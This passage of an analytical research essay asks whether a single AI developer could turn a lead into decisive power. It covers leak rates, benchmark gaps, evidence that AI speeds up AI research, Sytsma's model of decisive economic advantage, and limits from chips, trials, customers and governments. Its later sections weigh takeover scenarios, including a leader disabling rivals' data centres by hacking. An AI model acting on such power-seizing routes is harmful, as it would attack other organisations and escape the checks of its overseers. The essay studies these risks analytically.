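He withdrew the argument but still thought one project could win in a gradual takeoff. He thought a company already doing about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a head start. He still expected leaks to speed up less than research, but was no longer sure this would make up for the automatic shrinking of the lead.

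A follower can learn a secret from a leak or discover it independently, and its lag depends on whichever happens first. Suppose secrets leak after 12 months on average, the follower needs 24 months to rediscover one, and it can use what it learns immediately. The follower is then 12 months behind. The table shows its lag after research speeds up tenfold, and how long the progress made during that lag would have taken at the old pace.

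| Whose research becomes ten times faster | If secrets still last 12 months | If secrets last only 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies' | 2.4 months behind, or 2 years of old progress | 5 weeks behind, or 1 year of old progress |
| Only the leader's | 12 months behind, or 10 years of old progress | 5 weeks behind, or 1 year of old progress |

If leaks speed up as much as research, the leader gains nothing, even if no other company accelerates. If they don't, its advantage doubles when its rivals accelerate too and grows tenfold when only the leader does. The argument for a single winner therefore depends on secrets lasting, and it is much stronger if the leader can also keep the means of faster research to itself.

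It is hard to predict how quickly AI secrets will leak. Recruiting a spy or hiring away a researcher takes months however fast the research goes, and a company whose AI does most of the work can share its methods with fewer people. But better AI would make it easier to steal a model's weights and to understand stolen code.

### How large leads are now

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many standard tests of AI systems into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, up from the previous record of 169, according to Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain amounts to a little over four months of progress.

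Anthropic's lead lasted about a week. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month, and by November 17 Epoch AI had found it roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI must have been developing Astra while Anthropic was finishing Fable 5.2, so much of the apparent four-month lead came from the order in which the companies released their models.

A gap of a few points is also close to the smallest the index can distinguish. GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 166, a difference that would correspond to about two and a half months. The same analysis put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering, which may matter more to a company that wants AI to help build AI.

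Which company leads depends on the test. Epoch AI also graded models by hand on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were level on the index. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had found the two companies' previous models level at 65%. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, despite its weakness in software engineering.

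Chinese developers are slightly further behind. In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. After the release of Kimi K3, Interconnects estimated the gap at three to five months, which suggests that it has narrowed. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, both estimates also indicate roughly how long it takes before anyone with enough hardware can run a model as good as today's best proprietary system. If Chinese developers were seven months behind at the start of an 18-month takeoff, the leader would finish about 15 times ahead of them on the thousandfold assumption, compared with 4.6 times ahead of a rival that started four months behind.

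All of these comparisons use released models. If one company tests its models internally for three months before release and another for one month, and they release models with identical scores on the same day, the first company has a two-month lead. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own data show a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to an internal model.

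Published data on Anthropic's internal models give some idea of the size of the error. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compared two unreleased models with public ones from the same dates and found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic's scores were rising by 29 points a year, so this is about three weeks of progress. That is a small lead, but outsiders only know about the models that Anthropic let METR describe. A lead of a given number of points also represents less time when progress is faster. If the public index rose as fast as Anthropic's, a five-point lead would be about two months instead of four.

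### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI agents already write code, run experiments and repair research infrastructure at the leading companies. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026. If AI took over the rest of the work, it could shorten the takeoff by building its own successors.

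Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether progress could keep accelerating without any additional chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which leads to still better software, but each improvement is also harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on a number, *r*, which is how many times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes

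2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. When *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the previous one, so if the first takes six months, the fourth takes about two. When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress slows down. The dividing line is *r* = 1. Eth and Davidson thought the evidence on past software progress suggested that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

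Until recently, nobody outside the companies could check how much AI was contributing. METR based its estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic on eleven weeks its staff spent there between August and October 2026. The estimate, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which on a simple reading means that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

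The estimate depends on how METR analyzed the scores. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information to protect a lead also makes the lead harder for outsiders to measure.

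Another explanation for the faster progress comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing thread of short posts. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason. The likely cause was training models to reason at length using reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might be the same change arriving later. This fits the timing well, and METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. If this is the whole explanation, Anthropic got a one-time boost and there is no feedback loop yet.

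OpenAI's records of pretraining loss seem to show an even larger acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

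AI need not be the cause here either. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and released the benefits of two years of research and computing power in a few months. The older data support this. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A company catching up with its own delayed research will improve unusually fast for a while, whether people or AI do the work.

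Loss is also a weak measure of who is ahead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Scores on broader measures of ability have not sped up in the same way. METR has suggested that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes the idea as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed research note.

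In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI also estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks delegated to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers presumably don't delegate tasks that they expect the agents to fail, so the 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI can do, though a doubling in seven months is still fast.

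The agents do much worse at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that asked models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI used models with no prior exposure to the paper and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had prior exposure to the method and still did not fully match it.

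This was a single invention, and models can speed up research a great deal without inventing anything, by writing code and running experiments for people who do. But an intelligence explosion requires AI to do all of the research, including the inventing. People still have to supply many of the best ideas, and their pace limits how far the feedback can go.

Computing power is another limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Davidson, one of the two people behind the 2025 analysis, reconsidered it in *Updates from METR report* (2026) in light of the evidence from Anthropic. Progress there had roughly doubled in speed, although the computing power used for training had not grown faster than before. This counts against the extreme view that more research work is nearly useless without more chips, but leaves open the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will cap the speed-up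 at several times today's pace. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

Some improvements also help only in large models, so a company with a fixed supply of chips could run out of ways to benefit from new ideas. Davidson, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), concluded that this effect is probably small, based on a guess about how companies measure their progress. He asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

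The more widely a research speed-up is shared, the less it helps any one developer win. Anthropic's researchers work with models that nobody else can use, so some of their speed-up is theirs alone. But OpenAI's researchers also have unreleased models, and the two companies' best public models were level on the index a little over a year into Anthropic's speed-up. So far, AI-assisted research has sped up development without giving either company a clear lead.

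## When does an early lead grow instead of fading?

A company that is only a few months ahead could still win everything if being ahead helped it get further ahead. A better system could speed up the company's research. It also brings in more money, which pays for more computers, and attracts more customers, whose use of the system may show how to improve it. Sytsma (2026) modeled these effects for RAND, an American policy research institute, in *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

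Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback widens it until the follower cannot restore the balance. The leader and the follower are countries or blocs with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work people can do). This is a narrower idea than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because Sytsma leaves open whether a leader with a vastly larger economy could or would control the follower.

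### How the model works

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, *x*, is how much more productive the leader's technology makes each worker, human or AI. The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, *h*, is how much more computing capacity the leader has for running AI. Sytsma measures the gaps in natural logarithms, so 0 means the two sides are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

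Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

change in *x* = *φ* + *λx* × *x* + *β* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = *ξ* + *ρ* × *x* + *λz* × *z* − *τ* × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if it does)

change in *h* = *ψ* + *μ* × *y* + *λh* × *h*

The technology gap grows when the leader runs more AI than the follower, because developers learn how to improve AI by running it. AI counts only if it has hardware to run on, so the first equation takes the smaller of *z* and *h*. The deployment gap grows when the leader's technology is better, but a shortage of hardware limits this growth. The hardware gap grows with *y*, the gap in income, because a richer leader can build more data centers.

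| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| *λx* | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if the follower catches up by copying, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λz* | How quickly the follower catches up in using AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
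| *λh* | How quickly the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | How much the use of AI helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *μ* | How much a lead in income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *η* | How productive a unit of AI labor is compared with a human worker | 1 to 16 |
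| *α* | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |
| *δ* | The share of capital that wears out each year | 0.07 to 0.12 |

The income gap also depends on how quickly investors respond. Suppose that *x* and *z* add up to 1, so that the leader gets about 2.7 times as much out of its workforce. If factories and other capital expand immediately to match, the leader's income is also 2.7 times the follower's. If capital expands slowly, the leader's income is only about twice the follower's at first, and the ratio rises later. Slow investment delays the divergence in income but can't stop a technology gap that is already self-reinforcing.

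### Three ways for a gap to grow

The simplest way for a lead to grow is through self-improving technology, meaning *λx* is positive. If nothing else intervenes, copying by the follower closes half the technology gap in about five years when *λx* is −0.14, whereas the gap doubles in the same time when *λx* is +0.14. The gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, so doubling it turns a tenfold advantage into a hundredfold one.

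Deployment can also widen the gap, even if the follower copies quickly. Sytsma's example, the "development flywheel", sets *λx* and *λz* to −0.2 and both *β* and *ρ* to 0.9. A technology gap of 1 then supports a deployment gap of 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2), the point at which the follower's catching up balances the leader's gains. A deployment gap of that size supports a technology gap of about 20 (4.5 × 4.5), so the original gap of 1 keeps growing.

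In the "scaling wall" example, *λx* and *λz* are −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. A technology gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of only 0.4, which supports a technology gap of 0.08, so the lead fades. In general, when hardware is plentiful and *λx* and *λz* are both negative, the gap grows if

*β* × *ρ* > *λx* × *λz*.

For the flywheel, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is far more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. For the scaling wall, 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 is less than 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

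When hardware is scarce, better technology no longer leads to more use until the leader has built more data centers. The gap can still grow if the leader reinvests enough of its income in hardware. The test becomes

*β* × *μ* > *λx* × (*λh* + *μ*).

Sytsma also gives values for a "stable gap", in which the leader stays ahead without pulling away. The table applies both tests to the three examples.

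| Example | If hardware is plentiful | If hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, so the gap grows | 0.09 > 0.02, so the gap grows |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, so the gap grows | 0.01 < 0.015, so the gap shrinks |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, so the gap shrinks | 0.0005 < 0.06, so the gap shrinks |

The hardware shortage slows the growth of the flywheel's gap from doubling about once a year to doubling about every four and a half years. In the stable-gap example, only the shortage prevents divergence, and even then the gap takes about 30 years to shrink by half.

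### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters and followed each run for 20 years. Every run began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which the leader's outside advantages widened the gaps. Those advantages then faded, and feedback became the main influence on the gaps. The length of the head start is how long the outside advantages last, not how many months the follower trails by. Before any feedback, a three-month head start with *φ* at 0.1 puts the leader's technology only about 2.5% ahead, while a two-year head start with *φ* at 1 makes it about seven times as good.

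| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below a hundredfold | Income gap reaches a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

The gap closed in 20 to 24% of runs, no matter how long the head start was. This follows from the equations, in which only the strength of the feedback determines whether a gap grows. A longer head start only makes the gap large sooner.

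To become a hundred times richer than the follower in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the runs where the gap grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Those runs count as a decisive economic advantage because the gap would eventually become enormous, but a government or an investor with a 20-year horizon might hardly notice the difference.

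Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-improving technology. Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in 80 others, and deployment in only two, because a leader that deploys AI widely soon runs short of hardware. But the 96% share overstates how much of the divergence self-improvement caused, because Sytsma put every run with a positive *λx* in the self-improvement group, even if *λx* was tiny and the other loops caused most of the gap. In a newsletter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gave the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it.

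These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew each parameter independently and treated every value in its range as equally likely. The range for *λx* was −0.30 to 0.50, so *λx* was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. A positive *λx* means that technology is self-improving from the start, which in this model always makes the gap grow. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Someone who gives self-improving technology a 10% chance but accepts all the other ranges would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time, instead of 51%.

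The other ranges also favor divergence. Sytsma writes that there is no empirical precedent for *β* and *ρ*, and lets both vary from 0 to 1. Their product averages 0.25, while *λx* × *λz* is at most 0.108 when *λx* is negative. With plentiful hardware, average values of *β* and *ρ* are therefore more than enough to overcome the fastest catching up that the ranges allow.

The upper limit for *λx* is also doubtful. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, assumed that only the leader had automated its research, and guessed that a quarter of the speed-up would remain after copying. If the follower also automated its research, much of that advantage would disappear.

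Even if only the leader benefits, the calculation gives a fixed amount by which the gap would grow each year, about 0.5, rather than a growth rate proportional to the gap. If the gap instead grew by *λx* a year, with *λ* at 0.5, a gap of 1 would gain 0.5 a year and a gap of 4 would gain 2, so the growth would accelerate. The estimates support the claim that a leader would pull away quickly, but they do not show that its lead would grow at an increasing rate.

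### When the follower intervenes

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop a leader that was already well ahead. For each run that had reached a hundredfold gap, Sytsma went back to the moment when the leader's income was five times the follower's and changed the parameters from then on. One set of changes, "full-stack denial", represents restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and data center construction. Another, "ecosystem containment", represents measures that keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, such as technical standards and rules on government purchases.

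| Policy, starting at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-improving technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial usually fails against self-improving technology partly because Sytsma gave it a small effect. Even the strong version lowers *λx* by only 0.06, for example from 0.3 to 0.24, so the gap still widens on its own. A policy that stopped the leader from automating its research would change *λx* much more, but Sytsma didn't test one.

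The results only partly support Sytsma's conclusion that a weak early response works better than a strong late one. With self-improving technology, strong denial worked about 25% of the time if it began early, roughly twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. Without self-improving technology, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. These percentages come from only about 80 runs. Acting early is still sensible because a follower may not know whether the leader has self-improving technology, but the strength of the response can matter just as much as its timing.

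### How much depends on the assumptions

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly, so a shortage of workers never limits production. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and concludes that a decisive advantage could still arise. There, human labor matters less and less as AI spreads, but only if AI can replace people fairly easily.

Suppose AI already supplies nine times as much labor as people do, and the leader deploys 10% more of it. If AI can replace people perfectly, the leader's effective workforce grows by about 9%. If AI and people are fairly good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 2), it grows by about 7.5%. But if each mostly needs the other (an elasticity of 0.5), it grows by only about 1%, because there are too few people to do what the AI can't. Adding more AI then raises income very little, so a lead in deployment no longer brings in the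 money to buy more hardware.

People would probably remain important for some years. Even in the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does just under half of today's cognitive work by 2030, when the American economy is growing by 15% a year.

Sytsma also assumes that AI systems do what their operators intend, so the simulation results apply only if the developer stays in control.

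The two-bloc setup leaves out allies and neutral countries, which can matter a great deal. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, shows this with a different model. In that model, an economy's growth rate rises with its size, so the largest economy eventually outgrows the others. But if the other countries traded freely with one another, a country with 25% of world output would fall behind them as a group. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest.

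The parameters in Sytsma's model also stay constant, however large the gap becomes. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and may catch up faster. Sytsma acknowledges that if the model included this effect, the gap would eventually level off, though it could still be very large.

### When the leader is a company

The feedback loops that run through deployment and hardware are in some respects weaker for a company than for a country. A country that uses AI widely keeps most of the extra income, but when a company sells AI, much of the benefit goes to its customers, who may be anywhere and may also buy from its rivals.

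Anthropic is a useful example because it had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers' requests and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. The $9.7 billion is about 60% of its revenue, a far larger share than any country could devote to AI hardware.

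But Anthropic rents this computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its spending pays for data centers that others own. Google also develops competing models. When a contract ends, the owner can use the computers itself or rent them to a rival, so a lead in rented hardware lasts only as long as the contracts.

Anthropic also doesn't have to earn the money before spending it. Its commitments to buy cloud computing and lease chips total as much as $750 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 11 years of revenue at that pace. The company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion on hand. A follower with little revenue can raise money in the same way, as long as investors think it might catch up. The follower's hardware is limited by its low income in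 Sytsma's model, but by investors' confidence when the competitors are companies. Investors could suddenly favor the leader if they came to expect a single winner.

Customers can also leave. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and many customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. A country's lead in deployment is more durable because its businesses keep what they have learned about working with AI when they change suppliers.

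Some of that learning never reaches the developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how companies that build products on someone else's model learn its strengths and weaknesses and how best to adapt it. They may be reluctant to switch because part of this knowledge would be useless with another model, but the knowledge belongs to them and doesn't automatically improve the developer's next model.

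Deployment also conflicts with withholding, since selling access lets rivals train on the system's answers. In the model, selling access strengthens the deployment loop but also makes *λx* more negative, because the follower copies faster. A company that withholds its system has to rely mainly on self-improvement. Anthropic is pursuing self-improvement while selling access. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

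The suppliers are also harder to replace than the customers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of AI production with an index that reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The use of leading AI models scored about 1,150, about the score of a market split evenly among nine firms. The most advanced chipmaking machines scored 10,000, because a single company makes them. A developer that beat all its competitors would still depend on that company.

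To outgrow the rest of the world, according to Forethought, a single company would first have to monopolize the most advanced AI and then build up more physical capital, such as factories and robots, than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double its capital nine times, or once a month if rivals were going to catch up within nine months. Forethought estimates that capital would double once a year after human-level AI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world stopped growing. According to a later note, AI that had just gone through an intelligence explosion might double capital much faster. Forethought calls the scenario unlikely but plausible.

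### The case that AI will spread

Most technological leads have faded. Sytsma mentions Britain's early lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors, which both disappeared as other countries learned the techniques. Economists call inventions such as electricity general-purpose technologies, because nearly every industry can use them. These usually spread widely, but slowly, since businesses have to reorganize their work to benefit from them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI belongs in this category, along with other major technologies such as the internet.

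They have since restated this view, with a third researcher, for a period of much faster progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously. But they think that people and organizations will set the pace of change and that highly capable models will remain widely available. They don't think delays such as clinical trials are fixed, though, and want to find out how to shorten them.

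In Sytsma's model, widely available AI makes *λx* more negative, and slow-moving organizations make *ρ* smaller. Both help the follower, by an amount that depends on the speed of copying. Suppose that *β* and *ρ* are both 0.5 and *λz* is −0.2. With the fastest copying Sytsma allows, the technology gap halves in about 2.3 years, and the lead grows because the product of *β* and *ρ*, 0.25, is above the threshold of 0.06. If copying halved the gap in six months, the threshold would rise to about 0.28 and the lead would fade.

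Copying at that speed is plausible for AI models, since Chinese developers have reached the American level about seven months later on average. But Sytsma's technology gap covers the whole economy, and factories and hospitals change more slowly than software.

A lead can also last because organizations are slow to change. In the newsletter article, Sytsma points out that DeepSeek appeared to match the best American models in January 2025 without matching America's computing infrastructure. Even if everyone had equally good models, a country whose businesses had already reorganized around AI could stay richer for years, though its lead wouldn't necessarily grow.

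Forethought thinks AI would spread even if one country had a superintelligence, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. For example, an American system might earn more by instructing German workers in German factories than by waiting for new factories at home. The robots they built would be in Germany and could build more robots there. If several American companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The factories would still be German if there were only one American company, though it could charge far more.

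In a LessWrong discussion, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter replied that AI-driven progress would be faster than leaks, spying and the spread of technology, which happen at human speed. Even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it. This is a good reply if the leader builds everything itself, but in the German example the leader's own AI does the teaching, so the knowledge could spread as fast as the AI works.

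## What could stop a developer that is far ahead?

A developer with a superintelligence would have to turn its lead into power over its rivals before they built one too. If its lead were as short as today's leads, it would have a few months to get hardware, test its inventions, find customers and deal with any government that objected. It would also have to keep control of the system throughout.

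### Chips and electricity

svnt, who called AI a commodity in the making, also asked who would supply the hardware for a singularity. No AI company makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, and data centers depend on power stations and grids that mostly belong to other companies. A supplier that expected the developer to take over its own industry next might refuse to sell.

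Training costs are also rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and gives projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Companies might cut spending sharply if revenue disappoints, and a developer that withholds its system from customers gives up revenue.

A developer whose lead comes from better ideas needs less new hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that economic inputs can grow more slowly than capabilities if better algorithms drive the progress. The developer would also already own or rent many chips, and its system could find ways to use them more efficiently.

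Researchers disagree about how much better ideas can improve AI without more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates, from a small sample, how well research labor can replace computing power in AI development. In its baseline model, labor replaces computing power easily, so a thousand times as many AI researchers could greatly speed up progress on the same chips. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the extra researchers would mostly wait for computers. Which model is right depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in the largest systems.

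A better AI system doesn't automatically give a developer more AI researchers either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes how capable the AI researchers are from how many of them the available chips can run. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of its system, then builds a better one that needs ten times as much computing power per copy. The same chips can run only 1,000 copies of the new system. In the paper's model, growth slows if only capability improves, because a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. To sustain it, a developer that can't get more chips has to keep reducing the computing power each copy needs.

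A shortage of human researchers could also slow a leading developer. If AI systems lack research taste, running more of them helps less and less unless the number of human researchers also grows, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). But many AI researchers worry more about computing power. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), it came up in 11 of the 16 interviews that mentioned a possible limit on automated research. Some of the researchers thought building more capacity would solve the problem.

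Losing the chips it already uses would stop the developer, while a shortage of new ones would only slow it down. Cloud companies own much of that hardware and could switch it off, but they would have to realize what was happening and be willing to break contracts worth billions. The developer could protect itself by running copies of its system with several providers in several countries.

### Experiments, trials and construction

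Testing, manufacturing and construction could slow a developer that is far ahead. In January 2020, Moderna finalized the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized the vaccine in December. Testing and manufacturing took up most of those 11 months, so a superintelligence that could design vaccines instantly would have saved only two days. Building factories takes even longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024.

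The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call steps like these weak links, because they hold back everything that depends on them. Suppose that tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and that AI provides an unlimited amount of the tasks that now make up a fraction *s* of the economy. Income then rises to

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

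times its old level. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would make a country only about 2% richer. Unlimited amounts of half of all tasks would double its income. A tenfold increase would take 90% of tasks, and a hundredfold increase 99%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accordingly expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

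History offers some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation accounts for about half of past economic growth (summarized in Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026), yet growth has never exploded.

Forecasts of economic growth differ widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites results from Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply by the blogger Bayesian Investor, predicts at least 30% by then, on the assumption that automation will happen sooner. Even at 30% a year, the economy would grow by only about 9% during a four-month lead. A single company could grow much faster, but it would need some of the same factories and building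 sites as the rest of the economy.

A superintelligence could remove part of the delay. It could choose experiments better, run many at once and replace some with simulations, and its owner could hold trials in a country with permissive regulators. Even if it cut the time to build a chip factory from three and a half years to one, a follower four months behind would have its own superintelligence eight months before the leader's factory opened.

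Weak links protect rivals less against a leader that wants to do damage. Jones notes that weak links may speed up AI's risks even as they slow its benefits, because breaking a single link can do great damage. A developer that needed years to build its own chip industry might be able to disable a competitor's data centers in weeks by hacking them. The attack would be a crime and, if the competitor were foreign, might start a war.

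### Customers and weaker competitors

To take over banking, a developer would need licences, a service people trust and customers willing to move their money. One commenter in the original thread observed that Google is often bad at launching new products despite its enormous resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that consumers' trust in AI is still low on average and that many businesses are struggling to adopt it.

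The developer could buy companies that already have the licences and customers. Competition authorities can block these purchases, and the sellers would demand a higher price if they knew what the buyer was planning. But a buyer with a superintelligence might be very good at negotiating and at choosing companies whose sale would attract little attention.

The same commenter doubted that one very strong AI could beat a hundred weaker ones controlled by others. A leader with a tenth of the world's AI chips would have to get nine times as much work out of each chip as everyone else to match their combined output. In the earlier example of a four-month lead and an 18-month takeoff, the leader's system was about 4.6 times as capable as the follower's. If all the others were as good as that follower, together they would still do about twice as much work as the leader. With a two-month takeoff,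 the leader's system was 1,000 times as capable, and it would do over 100 times as much work as all the others combined.

Adding up work like this makes sense for jobs that many workers can share, such as checking code, but less sense for problems that need one very good idea. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. The owners of the weaker systems would also have to cooperate, but they would mostly be competing with one another until they noticed the danger.

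Rivals might not need to match the leader, however. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that they only have to become strong enough to resist, which usually takes less time than becoming strong enough to dominate. This is doubtful in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender hasn't fixed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that the software running power grids and water systems can go years without repairs.

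### The developer's own government

A government can stop a company smarter than itself by cutting off the company's electricity or arresting its executives, as long as the police and officials still follow orders.

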